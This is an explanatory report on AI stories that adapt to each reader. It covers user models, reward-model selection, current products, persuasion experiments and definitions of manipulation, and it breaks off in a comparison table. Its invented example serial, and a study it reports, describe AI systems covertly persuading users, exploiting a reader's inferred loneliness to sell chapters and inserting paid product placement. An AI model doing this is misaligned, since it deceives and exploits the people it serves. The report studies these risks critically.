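# Personalised generative storytelling: risks to consumers from stories that adapt to each user

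## What adaptive generative stories are and how they work

Personalised generative storytelling uses artificial intelligence to write, voice or draw a story while someone is using it, and to change that story to suit the person. Most current systems use large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and some add generated speech and pictures. Fiction that responds to its audience is much older than these models, but until recently somebody had to write every scene in advance. Generating scenes during use gives readers far more variety, but it also raises three worries for consumers. A story may steer people without their noticing, the system may collect or guess private facts about them, and outsiders will struggle to check a text that is different for each person.

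### A definition and five test cases

A narrative counts as an adaptive story if the system generates it during use, it differs because of information about the particular user, and the user does not dictate all the differences.

An instruction that a user gives an interactive story, such as "open the cellar door", becomes information about the user when the system keeps it as evidence of what that person likes, fears or will probably do next. Otherwise, it is just an event in the plot. The stored description of the user is called the user model. It can include things the user stated, such as a favourite genre, and things the system inferred, such as a guess at their age.

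The condition about dictating details matters most for consumers. People who ask for a story about a dragon in Lisbon know why it has a dragon, but when the system adds other details based on a user model, they usually can't tell which ones it chose for them, or why.

| Case | Generated during use? | Changed by information about this user? | Does the system decide some of the differences? | Adaptive story? |
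|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching film | No: the studio shot every path beforehand | Only by choices at the forks | No: the viewer picks among fixed paths | No |
| Recommendation feed | No: it ranks finished items | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prompt-to-episode service | Yes | No, if it uses only the prompt | Only by chance | No |
| Companion chatbot | Yes | Yes, if it keeps a memory of the user | Yes | Only when the talk carries a plot |
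| One-off personalised storybook | No: the book is complete before anyone opens it | Yes: a name, a photograph | Yes | No |

The branching story is the clearest example of a story that is not an adaptive generative one. When Audible put two Choose Your Own Adventure titles on Amazon's smart speakers, Fortune (2019) reported that one had 28 possible endings and the other had 37. Actors read all of them, so a patient listener could hear every ending.

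Other cases are borderline. A prompt-to-episode service would count as adaptive if it used a subscriber's viewing history to settle whatever the prompt left open. A storybook app would count if it wrote tonight's chapter around whatever the child asked to hear again yesterday. Companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or a fictional character, already count some of the time. The Google Play listing for *Character AI* advertises characters that remember past conversations and adapt to the user's style, and role-play with plot twists as well as plain chat. This overlap is the main reason findings about chatbots are relevant to stories, but they apply only loosely because narrators, unlike chatbots, often don't address the user directly.

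### One serial, two readers

Suppose a company runs *Low Water*, a nightly mystery serial for phones. (The company, the serial and its readers are invented.) Each episode lasts about ten minutes. The system generates each scene as the reader reaches it. At the end of a scene, the reader can type a line to the investigator, Agnes Pell.

Victor told the app at sign-up that he likes puzzles he can solve. He has enlarged the text, opens the app at nine, rereads passages with times and dates in them, and types long theories to Pell. The system has inferred that he is retired and probably over seventy. Dana asked for ghost stories without gore. She opens the app after midnight on weekdays, skips lists of clues, and replies fastest when a character is lonely or in trouble. The system has inferred that she works shifts and lives alone. Neither of them told the app the things it inferred.

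In episode nine both readers reach the same plot point: Pell discovers that someone has cut a page out of the harbour log. Victor's version runs:

> The log went from the thirteenth of March to the fifteenth in the same square hand. Pell counted sixteen leaves on the left of the binding thread and fifteen on the right. The cut was straight, so whoever made it had brought a blade and taken some time. High water on the fourteenth had come at 11.40, and after ten only three people had a key to this room.

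Dana's version:

> The office was cold but the kettle was still warm. Pell turned the pages of the log because it was easier than going home. The entries went from the thirteenth of March to the fifteenth. She ran her thumb down the gap and felt the edge where a page had been. On the stairs behind her, the harbourmaster said her name gently, like a man who had been hoping for company.

Both versions have the same plot, but Victor gets evidence to work on, while Dana gets an empty building and a lonely man. She may or may not realise that the system selected the man for a reason.

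### From signals to the next scene

The cycle behind those passages has five steps: collecting signals, building the user model, generating continuations, selecting one, and updating the memory.

Signals are raw observations. Some are explicit, like Victor's request for puzzles, and others are by-products of use, such as reading speed, a typed reply, an abandoned episode or a return the next night. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), sorts the inputs to personalisation into observed performance, inferred preferences and explicit requests. It also cites a review of 23 empirical studies in which systems that both sense a player's emotions and change the experience in response were comparatively uncommon, despite the idea's popularity.

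The system then condenses the signals into a user model, which can be a string of numbers or a paragraph of ordinary English. *PREFINE* (Ueda and Takayanagi, 2025), a research method for personalised plots, uses a language model instructed to act as an expert to review a user's past ratings and describe their tastes. *StoryLens* (Cui, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a project on rewriting novels for particular readers, collected reviews by 780 people on the book site Goodreads and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to turn them into profiles under five headings: plot, characters, language, worldview and theme. A system can start with little history. In one of the two datasets used for *PREFINE*, each user's history was a single choice between two plots.

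Once the system has a user model, it assembles a prompt to generate candidates for the next passage, called continuations. One working example is *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure from the company Latitude that has been running since 2019. According to Latitude's *Playing AI Dungeon*, the prompt begins with standing instructions and the plot essentials, followed by "story cards" about the world, a summary, retrieved memories and the recent text, with the player's last action near the end. *Low Water* would add the user model to this prompt. Because language models generate text partly at random, the same prompt yields a different scene on each run, so a service can easily produce five or ten candidates.

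At the selection step the system scores the candidates and shows the winner. If $p$ is the user model and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the continuations, the reader sees

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i} f(p, y_i),$$

where $f$ is a reward model, a separate program that maps a reader and a text to one number. Cui and colleagues built theirs from pairs of rewrites in which one suited a given profile better than the other. Writing $s_w$ for the score of the better rewrite and $s_l$ for the score of the worse one, training minimises

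$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\left(1 + e^{-(s_w - s_l)}\right).$$

If the two texts score equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the better text scores two points higher, and rises to 2.13 if the worse text does. Over many pairs, the scores come to match the ranking.

*StoryLens* uses its scorer during training, not while someone reads. The writing model produces a group of rewrites, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A live service could train this way, choose among finished candidates, or do both. In every case, stories are optimised for whatever $f$ measures. The *StoryLens* scorer estimates how well a story fits a reader's declared tastes. A company could instead train the same scorer on an engagement signal, such as whether the reader came back the next day, without changing the rest of the system.

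*PREFINE* personalises a story by revising it. The system writes a first draft with no information about the user. The same language model then acts as a simulated reader, with instructions to respond as this user would. It draws up three to five criteria, scores the draft against them, gives reasons and proposes changes. The system then uses another prompt to rewrite the story, and the loop runs for up to seven rounds. For Victor, the criteria might include "every clue appears before the detective explains it".

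The last part is memory. *AI Dungeon* cannot send all of a long adventure to its model, so it ranks stored memories by their relevance to the latest action and includes as many as fit. Latitude says memories get roughly a quarter of the space left after the required items, and recent text gets about half. Retrieval can fail, and the stored record can be wrong. Luo and colleagues point out that a missed memory erases an event, while a wrong interpretation, once stored, spreads into later dialogue. A structured record of facts helps a good deal. Luo and colleagues describe an in-game coaching assistant whose accuracy about the state of play, across 200 logged sessions, rose from 20% with prompting alone to 83.5% after its developers moved that information into explicit rules. *Low Water* needs one memory for the plot and another for the reader. If the system wrongly infers that Dana lives alone,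 the error will affect scenes for months without producing a visible contradiction.

### How well the personalisation works

Ueda and Takayanagi tested *PREFINE* on 955 pairings of a story premise with a user's history. A separate judging model chose its plots 67% of the time over plots from a prompt with the raw history pasted in, and 83% of the time over plots that had gone through the same revising loop with generic criteria. These percentages cover fewer than half of the comparisons, because the researchers discarded every case in which the judge's verdict flipped when the two plots swapped places (about 499 of the 955 on average). Most of the improvement seems to come from the short list of criteria. The full system beat a version without the criteria 69% of the time, but it beat a version without the written description of the user only 51% of the time.

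Human readers broadly agreed. Fourteen graduate students each ranked four sets of three stories, with 1 as the best. The average rank was 1.35 for *PREFINE*, 1.98 for generic revision and 2.67 for the pasted history. On average, these readers preferred a polished story written without knowledge of them to an unpolished one written for them. Only the gap between *PREFINE* and generic revision is evidence for personalisation itself, and fourteen students is a small panel.

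The *StoryLens* results are similarly hard to interpret. In a pilot with ten people and eight books, adapting the style of a passage barely raised satisfaction (3.43 to 3.51), while adding scene detail, emotion and interaction between characters raised it to 4.27. This second gain is larger, but richer scenes might please almost anyone. The reward model picked the better-fitting rewrite in about 86% of test pairs, and in 77% of the hardest ones. However, the rankings behind those pairs were machine-generated, and human checkers agreed with 81% of a sample. The writing model trained against this reward model beat its earlier version in 80% of comparisons judged by the same reward model, but its score on an outside measure rose only from 7.59 to 7.78.

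A cleaner experiment would give the generator somebody else's profile and test whether readers notice. Luo and colleagues describe one project that compared inferred, true and mismatched profiles, mostly with simulated players and then with a pilot of twelve people. They also report on a puzzle game on Google Play, where players completed 55% of the levels that a language model had tuned to them and 35% of levels with random settings. Completion already differed on the first level, before the system had any personal history, so personalisation may not explain the gap.

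*PREFINE* revises whole plots and *StoryLens* rewrites existing chapters, so neither has to write the next scene while a reader waits. On the longer plots, each *PREFINE* round adds some 3,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and 1,000 of output, which would be easier to fit between episodes of a nightly serial than within one. Current models can probably fit a story to a sparse description of someone's taste well enough for that person to prefer it, but nobody has measured well how strong that preference is in a live serial.

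### The drama manager

Researchers in interactive fiction worked on the control problem long before language models, and they called the controlling component the drama manager. In *Façade* (2005), a one-act play by Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern, the program tracks what the player does and picks the next dramatic beat from a prewritten set so that tension rises and falls roughly on schedule. *PaSSAGE* (2007) added a user model, which estimated a player's preferred style from their actions and used it to choose among prepared encounters. Both programs chose from scenes that people had written. *Towards Enhanced Immersion and Agency for LLM-based Interactive Drama* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that leaves much of the writing to language models. The models play the characters, and a "director" program reviews the upcoming plot points every five moments in light of the player's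 behaviour. It can make only one change each time, either altering an unfinished plot point or adding a new one, because with more freedom the model drifted into events that had little to do with the story. *Low Water* would need similar limits to keep Victor and Dana on one mystery.

### Products in late 2026

Most products on the market respond to what people type or tap, and far fewer are known to keep a description of the reader and use it to generate the story.

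*AI Dungeon* is the oldest and most open of them. Players can type nearly anything and the story responds. Latitude's list of what it sends to the model includes only story material, with no separate profile of the reader. The game therefore adapts to the adventure a person has typed and only indirectly to the person. The company's newer platform, *Voyage*, opened to everyone in August 2026 and keeps a firmer record of inventory, health and relationships, which are also facts about the fiction.

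The chatbot company Character.AI launched *Stories* in November 2025, when it ended open-ended chat for under-18s. According to Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots*, users choose two or three characters and a genre, write or auto-generate a premise, and then make frequent choices while the AI guides the plot. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025) reports that the company promises not to recycle sensitive content from old chats in *Stories*, which limits how far the format can adapt to a person's past. Fixed choices may have benefits beyond safety. Luo and colleagues summarise an experiment with 130 players in which those who typed freely and got generated replies felt more autonomy than those who picked preset options, but reported more mental effort, lower usability and less trust. The overall experience did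 not differ significantly between the two groups.

The company has kept adding formats. In April 2026 it launched *Books*, which lets users play inside classic novels (Vasipenok, 2026, *Character.AI feature lets you step inside your favorite classic novels*). In July it released three short video dramas, and viewers can talk and role-play with the cast after each episode (Vivek, 2026, *Microdramas are booming, and Character.AI is turning it into a two-way obsession*). The episodes are the same for everyone, so any adaptation happens in the conversation afterwards.

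*Audible Announces Launch of New Features to Bring Listeners Into the Story* (Cox, 2026) reports Audible's limited test of a comparable audio format in the United States and Britain, beginning with *Dracula*. A character speaks first and gives the listener a role, a goal and something to lose. The listener answers in their own words, and the character reacts in real time. This is live generation by a large publisher, although the only personal input Cox describes is what the listener says during the scene.

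Meta's *StoryKit* is a personalised storybook app. A parent picks a character, a setting and a lesson such as courage, and the app produces a complete illustrated and narrated story (Hall, *Meta testing StoryKit, an AI iPhone app that creates ‘personalized children’s stories’*). The hero can be based on a photograph of a child, a relative or a toy (PCWPlus, *A Meta AI már esti mesét is tud olvasni a gyerekednek*). In July 2026, Meta was piloting the app in a few countries, including Mexico but not the United States, and weighing feedback before any expansion (Jha, 2026, *Meta tests StoryKit AI App for personalised children’s bedtime stories*). A small app called FairyAI is closer in form to *Low Water*, because heroes that a child invents return in new chapters night after night.

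*Showrunner*, from the start-up Fable, is the standard example of a prompt-to-episode service. It launched in July 2025, with Amazon as an investor, and turned typed prompts into animated scenes and episodes. The large studios had announced less than the excitement around them implied. Disney told investors in November 2025 that it planned to let Disney+ subscribers create and watch short user-made videos, so subscribers would decide how the videos differed. Netflix withdrew its interactive *Black Mirror* film in May 2025 and, in the same month, announced generative AI for advertisements that blend into the look of its shows. That plan changes the advertisements but not the plots.

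## Whether a story fitted to the reader persuades more

Suppose Dana is more nervous about walking home after a month of *Low Water*. The serial may have affected her as any gripping crime story affects its readers, or fitting it to her may have added to the effect. Experiments support the first possibility reasonably well, but there is much less evidence for the second because most studies that personalise a story change several other things at the same time.

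### How absorption could change beliefs

The usual explanation of why stories persuade comes from Green and Brock (2000), who studied narrative transportation in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. Transportation is the state of being absorbed in a story, with attention, imagery and feeling all focused on its events. The term comes from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared readers to travellers who lose touch with home for a while and return slightly changed.

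Green and Brock proposed three ways in which absorption might persuade readers. Absorbed readers argue back less, because they are reluctant to stop and dispute a point and because stories seldom state their points outright. Vivid events can feel like personal experience, which strongly shapes attitudes. Readers who grow fond of a character may also give weight to what that character believes or goes through.

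They wrote 15 statements to measure absorption, and readers rated each from one to seven. Their main test story was a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping mall. In the first experiment, with 97 students, the more absorbed half thought stabbings were more common than the less absorbed half did (11.35 against 10.26 on an index that goes up to 16). The more absorbed students also leaned towards restricting psychiatric patients' freedom, although that difference could have been chance. Labelling the story as fiction or as journalism made almost no difference.

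Green and Brock tested whether people who already feared stabbings found the story more gripping. Among 50 students who had stated their beliefs weeks earlier, those beliefs did not predict absorption. In a later experiment with 258 participants, they used reading instructions to lower absorption, and agreement with the story's implications also fell. This is better evidence that absorption causes agreement, because the experimenters changed absorption themselves.

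The idea that absorbed readers argue back less is harder to test. Green and Brock asked students to list their thoughts while reading, planning to count those for and against each belief, but the students wrote things like "Horrifying", which were neither. A second experiment found that absorbed readers noticed fewer false notes in the text. A later version of the theory, described in *Does the Story Matter?* (Devasia, Zhao and Lee, 2025), treats absorption and arguing back as mutually exclusive, so anyone who argues back was not absorbed enough. If this is true by definition, no experiment could contradict it.

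A later review by Green and Appel (2024) still links absorption to lower resistance and to changes in attitude and behaviour. In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) summarise two analyses of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people mark the comments that changed their minds. Neither found that comments that told a story were clearly more successful. But those stories are short anecdotes inside arguments, and their readers came to debate, so the results are weak evidence about a ten-minute episode that someone reads in bed.

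The theory does not clearly predict whether a story fitted to the reader will persuade more. The questionnaire includes a statement about whether the events are relevant to the reader's everyday life, and in *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (2004) Green found that 152 students were more absorbed when a story seemed more realistic to them. Both suggest that familiar details should help. However, Green and Brock thought absorption works partly by distancing readers from their own experience. A detail from Dana's own street might draw her into the story, or it might turn her attention back to her own life.

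### The As-If Machine

The most thorough test of a story built around its reader is a pair of experiments in *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026). The experiments test a system that helps people write a story about their own lives after some event, such as a cyberattack on satellites. The result meets the definition of an adaptive story, although the user does much of the writing.

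Participants first fill in a form about their circumstances and routines, which the system turns into a written profile. Four agents, each a language model with its own instructions, then take over:

- The Initializer writes an opening in which the event reaches this particular person. The participant sees it at the top of the page.
- The Predictor forecasts how the event would affect that person.
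- The Storyteller combines the opening and the forecast into a short plot, which the participant does not see.
- The Autocompleter reads all of this and the text so far, and offers a few words whenever the participant pauses. Pressing Tab accepts them.

In early tests, users objected when the system finished "I was..." with an emotion they did not feel, so the researchers told the Autocompleter not to write thoughts or feelings. In the experiments, people accepted 4,068 of its 23,496 suggestions. The system mostly supplied plot and settings such as streets and kitchens, while participants described the worry themselves.

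The first experiment (N=1,007) concerned science funding. Participants spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait for a specialist, which a hospital scheduler blamed on cuts to training grants. In the second (N=894), participants had seven minutes to write about a satellite attack that disrupted payments, navigation and phones. Each experiment had two control groups. One read an expert-written vignette on the same issue, to test whether writing with the machine persuades more than reading an ordinary story. The other used the machine to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours, to test whether co-writing alone produces the effect.

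Ashkinaze and colleagues measured attitudes to policy and psychological closeness, meaning how close the risk felt to a person's own life. The table gives the machine's advantage in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers varied.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the expert vignette | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated co-writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
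| Attitudes, against the expert vignette | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Attitudes, against unrelated co-writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

If answers follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.36 puts the average user of the machine ahead of about 64% of the comparison group. An advantage of 0.54 puts them ahead of about 71%, and 0.16 ahead of about 56%. In the original units, people who had written about the satellite attack rated how important the issue was to them at 83 out of 100, against 72 after the vignette and 69 after unrelated writing.

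So the machine made both risks feel closer by about the same amount, but it shifted opinion substantially on only one of them. The vignettes hardly shifted opinion on either. Compared with people who had written about celebrities or coloured sounds, their readers ended up slightly less supportive on science funding and slightly more supportive on satellites, but both gaps are small enough to be chance. Because the vignettes persuaded so little, doing better than them doesn't show that the machine would do better than a really good fixed story.

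### Personal relevance or absorption?

Ashkinaze and colleagues credit personal relevance more than absorption, because of a mediation analysis. This is a way of splitting a total effect into the routes by which it might have travelled. Let $a$ be the machine's effect on closeness and $b$ the rise in attitudes that goes with each extra standard deviation of closeness. The route through closeness alone is then

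$$a \times b = 0.37 \times 0.42 \approx 0.15,$$

using both experiments together and the vignette as the comparison. A longer route, in which closeness increases absorption and absorption then affects attitudes, contributes $0.37 \times 0.61 \times 0.21 \approx 0.05$. The route through absorption alone contributes almost nothing. Together these routes account for 59% of the machine's effect on attitudes.

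The weak point is $b$, which is only a correlation. The experimenters assigned people to the machine at random, so $a$ is a causal estimate, but they did not randomise closeness. They measured it after the task, in the same questionnaire as absorption and attitudes. A person who already worried about satellites would score high on both closeness and attitudes without either causing the other. Some of the questions also nearly overlap. One closeness item is about whether satellite cybersecurity feels relevant to the participant's life, and the attitude index includes how important it is to them personally.

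Ashkinaze and colleagues calculated how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to reduce the estimated effect through closeness to zero. It would have to produce a correlation of about 0.40 between the unexplained parts of the two measures in the science experiment, and at least 0.56 in the satellite one. These are fairly high correlations, but overlapping questions could account for part of them.

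One of the science results also looks odd. Compared with unrelated writing, the estimated effect through closeness is 0.33, yet the total effect on attitudes is only 0.10. Either something about the machine reduced support by 0.23, or $b$ is too high. If $b$ were about 0.12 instead of 0.41, the effect through closeness would roughly equal the total effect. The reduction could also be real. About 13% of the complaints in that experiment came from people who were so caught up in their own medical predicament that they lost sight of science funding as a policy.

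The design also doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the form, the opening, the hidden plot and the co-writing together. No participant wrote from a stranger's profile, or read a finished story about themselves without co-writing it.

### Letters from the future

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of fitting a story to its reader, and found no benefit. The trial, released in March 2026, analysed data from 1,654 American parents. Each parent read about two versions of 2050, one in which the public had backed a package of climate policies and one in which it had rejected the package. A control group read these as factual reports. A second group read AI-generated letters from an unnamed person living in 2050. The third group gave their child's name, age,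 gender and location, chose an avatar, and read letters signed by that child as an adult.

Parents then rated their support for the policy package from one to seven. At the end they could keep a 50-cent bonus or give it to a tree-planting charity.

Neither kind of letter had a detectable effect on policy support or donations. Compared with the factual report, the stranger's letters changed policy support by −0.01 points (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.18) and the child's letters by −0.05 points (−0.25 to 0.14). Donations were 46% in the control group, 50% after the stranger's letters and 51% after the child's, differences that could easily be due to chance. The two sets of letters did not differ reliably from each other on either outcome. The upper end of the interval for the child's letters is a gain in policy support of about 0.08 standard deviations, well below the satellite result.

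The stranger's letters raised readers' empathy for people living in 2050 by 0.63 points on a seven-point scale, and the child's letters raised it by 0.54. In an exploratory analysis, however, letter readers thought the good future less likely than report readers did, which may have offset some of the benefit.

The trial's main weakness is that its main analysis excludes the 31.7% of participants who did not read both scenarios, out of 2,422 who passed the quality checks. Powdthavee and colleagues had registered this rule in advance, so they did not choose it to suit the results. But the exclusion happened after random assignment and removed more people from some groups than from others. It left 659 people in the control group, 515 in the group with a stranger's letters and 480 in the group with a child's. If the three groups began at an equal size of about 807, then roughly 82%, 64% and 59%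 of them, respectively, read both scenarios.

The people who remained are therefore no longer split purely at random. The groups looked similar in politics, income and education, but they may have differed in patience or interest in the subject. I can only guess which way this would shift the result, because two explanations are plausible.

The parents who stopped reading the letters were probably the least taken with them. If so, excluding those parents would have made the letters look more persuasive, which makes the null result more convincing. But the letters may instead have driven away the parents they upset most, who might have been the easiest to persuade. Analysing everyone assigned, including those who stopped reading, would avoid this problem. It would also be closer to what a company or regulator wants to know, because a story has little effect on people who abandon it.

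### Why the results might differ

The topic is the best-supported explanation. Climate change is a familiar issue, and average support for the policy package was already 5.8 out of 7. The effect also varied with familiarity in the As-If Machine experiments. The machine raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the vignette among people who knew little about science funding, but had no effect among those who knew more. Attitudes to science funding also seem to have been more settled than attitudes to satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues found about 30 times as many news stories on science funding as on satellites over two years, and political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in attitudes to science funding, compared with 0.7% for satellites.

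That explanation isn't proven, because the two experiments differed in other ways. The second asked seven attitude questions instead of two, and had a revised interface and a different scenario. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested several of these differences as alternative explanations and found little support for them, except that differences between the two vignettes could explain about a fifth of the gap against the vignette.

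Another possibility is that writing persuades more than reading. People who write their own story have to work out for themselves what would go wrong, and several participants said they had never noticed how much they relied on card payments until they tried to write about an evening without them. But how persuaded participants were was unrelated to how much of the system's text they accepted or how much in charge of the story they felt. No experiment has compared writing a personal story with reading the same story, so co-writing remains a plausible explanation. The distinction matters for products because readers of a serial like *Low Water* mostly read, typing only an occasional line.

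The stories also differed in how deeply they were fitted. The child's letters matched the stranger's almost word for word, apart from the greeting, the name, the city and a wedding, whereas the As-If Machine built its whole scenario around the participant's circumstances. *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (Quan, Olalere and colleagues, 2026) suggests that deeper fitting can affect people who only read. In the study, 31 adults aged 61 to 82 were given four short stories about health habits, two fixed and two built around the reader's own goal and main obstacle. The personalised stories scored 0.58 points higher for relevance and 0.40 higher for relatability on seven-point scales, with no reliable gain in empathy. Only eight of the 29 readers who gave spoken comments explicitly identified the personalisation. The study did not measure persuasion, and some of the gain may come from matching the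 topic to the reader's goal, because the fixed stories were all about eating.

The results also depend on the comparison texts. The factual climate report had much the same content as the letters, so the climate trial mostly tested the form of the message. The As-If Machine's science vignette was about a girl whose cancer was cured, while the machine's users wrote about a long wait for a doctor, so some of the machine's advantage may come from its subject matter.

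### Personalised arguments

Far more experiments have tested language models that argue than models that tell stories. The experiments on arguments can show whether knowing the audience helps a persuader, but people usually recognise an argument as an attempt to persuade them.

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to bodily signals, summarises earlier work on tailoring, which has had mixed results. Messages matched to a person's personality or values have sometimes persuaded people more than generic ones, and GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic facts about its opponent. Other large studies found that tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt. The paper also describes experiments on charity appeals in which a chatbot's emotional style changed trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations, a result similar to that of the letters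 trial.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) estimated that tailored messages were associated with 0.08 units of extra attitude change, personal questions with 0.09 and calls to action with 0.38. Openly argumentative framing was associated with 0.33 units less change. Because these figures are associations, they may partly reflect how chatbots respond to different people. For example, a chatbot probably argues more with someone who isn't changing their mind.

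The largest test of hidden persuasion in everyday use is reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). In the study, 3,160 people first used a general-purpose chatbot for four weeks without any persuasion. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single conversation of open persuasion by a chatbot on the same issue. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points.

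Those numbers measure persuasion in general, not the extra effect of personalisation. In every group, participants who already used AI could bring over their preferences from their old chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show what effect this had.

The hidden attempt was weak partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered it. Whoever controls a story's plot can avoid this problem by bringing up a subject every night. But even among people the hidden arguments reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068, and users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded. A typical hidden mention ran to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A story could spend far more words on a subject than a hidden mention did, but nobody knows whether it would then work like the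 passing mention or like the open conversation.

Compared with the control group, users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to keep using it. Readers of fiction may be less alert to bias and attempts to persuade them, because they expect characters to have opinions.

### What the experiments leave out

The story experiments each took place in a single sitting, and the researchers measured the results within minutes. The study by Velez and colleagues lasted longer but did not test stories. In a side experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. Attitudes rose by 0.17 standard deviations at first and were still 0.10 higher three weeks later. It is unknown whether many small effects from a nightly serial would add up over months or whether readers would get used to them.

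Commercial outcomes are missing as well. The only money at stake in these story experiments was the 50-cent bonus, and none of them measured whether readers bought a product, paid for a subscription or chose one brand over another. Someone might feel closer to a risk, or fonder of a character, without spending anything differently. (Whether a story can keep people reading for longer is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

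No one has properly tested the effect of hidden intent in fiction either. Ashkinaze and colleagues told participants the general scenario beforehand, but note that someone else using the system might not. A fair test would give two groups the same story and tell only one of them its aim. Whether hiding the aim is wrong, even when it fails, depends on what counts as manipulation.

How a story is fitted to the reader also matters. The As-If Machine put participants into the story, whereas *Low Water* leaves Dana out of the plot and adjusts the mood, characters and pace to suit her. *PREFINE* and *StoryLens* also adjust stories to a reader's tastes, but neither project tested whether the adjusted stories persuade more.

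The cleaner test of personalisation suggested earlier, comparing a story fitted to the reader with one fitted to somebody else's profile, would also work for persuasion if both versions kept the same plot and message. The experiment would need to be large. Ashkinaze and colleagues planned for about 300 people per group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting an extra 0.1 standard deviations from the fitting alone, an experiment would need about 1,570 people per group.

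## Manipulation and hidden advertising inside a story

Whether an adaptive story is manipulative depends on how it influences readers and what they could have known about that influence, not on how much it changes their minds. A company can wrong its readers by trying to steer them even if it fails, and a story that changes many minds can be entirely honest. Competing definitions of manipulation also classify some ordinary features of fiction differently.

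Three versions of *Low Water* bring out the disagreement.

- In the suspense version, Dana has told the app that she likes to be kept on edge, so the system puts footsteps on the stairs where Victor gets a tide table.
- In the loneliness version, the system has inferred that Dana is lonely. It ends a free episode with Agnes Pell alone in the harbour office, asking Dana not to leave her there. The next chapter costs £2.
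- In the tea version, Pell carries a flask of Corran tea (an invented brand) and tends to trust people who drink it, because Corran pays the company.

### Rival definitions

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Persuasion, in their sense, openly offers reasons or incentives. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one, and the victim knows it. Manipulation differs from both because the target doesn't realise that someone else is influencing the decision.

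They illustrate this with a person who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If friends put martinis in front of this person, the temptation is obvious, and giving in is still the person's own choice. If other friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them, that is manipulation, even though the result is better.

Nobody sees everything that influences them. Susser and colleagues argue that people get by on assumptions that are usually reliable, and they call an influence hidden when it defeats those assumptions. Smokers, for example, understand roughly why cigarette packets carry gruesome pictures. If they learned that the alcohol lobby had paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers, they would rightly feel manipulated.

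This handles the suspense version well. Dana can't tell which footsteps the system added for her, but she understands why a mystery has footsteps in it. In the other two versions, she wrongly assumes that Pell's plea and flask are there for the sake of the story.

The loneliness version also shows a weakness in the account. If the app announced, "We wrote this ending because you seem lonely," the influence would no longer be hidden and so would not count as manipulation, yet it would still seem to take advantage of her. Susser and colleagues accept this kind of result. They argue that a blatant guilt trip is not manipulative, because it either leaves people no real choice or moves them by bad reasons. Other philosophers they discuss, including Anne Barnhill, think it is manipulative.

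A second group of definitions depends on whether the influence bypasses reasoning. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Susser and colleagues quote, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage" a person's capacity to reflect. This definition covers the announced version of Pell's plea, but it is far too broad. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), which offers a definition for AI systems that use language, acknowledges that its definition also covers stories that play on emotions, jokes that briefly mislead and entertainment with plot twists. That would make all three versions of *Low Water* manipulative, along with most crime fiction. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) combines the two ideas by defining manipulation as influence that exploits weaknesses in how people judge, often covertly or by bypassing deliberation. The word "often" leaves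 open which of these features is essential.

Automated systems add a further difficulty because there may be nobody who intends to manipulate the user. Susser and colleagues require that someone intends the influence to be hidden. But suppose the company trains its scorer on sales. If scenes in which somebody needs Dana sell more chapters, the system will produce more of them without any employee deciding to use her loneliness. *Alignment of Language Agents* drops the requirement of intent for this reason and instead considers whether the person's response served the system's objective.

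Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, avoid a single definition and separate four things to examine:

- Incentive: does influencing the person raise the system's score in training? In the loneliness version it does, because the scene makes Dana feel needed, she pays, and the payment raises the score. The system may still fail to learn this.
- Intent: does the system behave as though it were planning around its effect on the person? One test is to change the circumstances and see whether it adjusts to keep its influence. If Dana stopped responding to lonely men and the serial soon supplied an injured dog, that would be some evidence. Carroll and colleagues stress that this way of talking implies nothing about a machine's mind and doesn't excuse its designers.
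- Covertness: how far is the person unaware of what the system is trying to change?
- Harm: is the person worse off than they would have been otherwise? This needs a sensible comparison, because people's tastes and moods change anyway.

| Version | Hidden influence? | Bypasses reasoning? | Incentive, intent, covertness and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspense | No: the reader expects it | Yes, like most fiction | An incentive, but little covertness or harm |
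| Loneliness | Yes, if someone means to hide the reason for the scene | Yes | Strong incentive and high covertness; intent is hard to establish |
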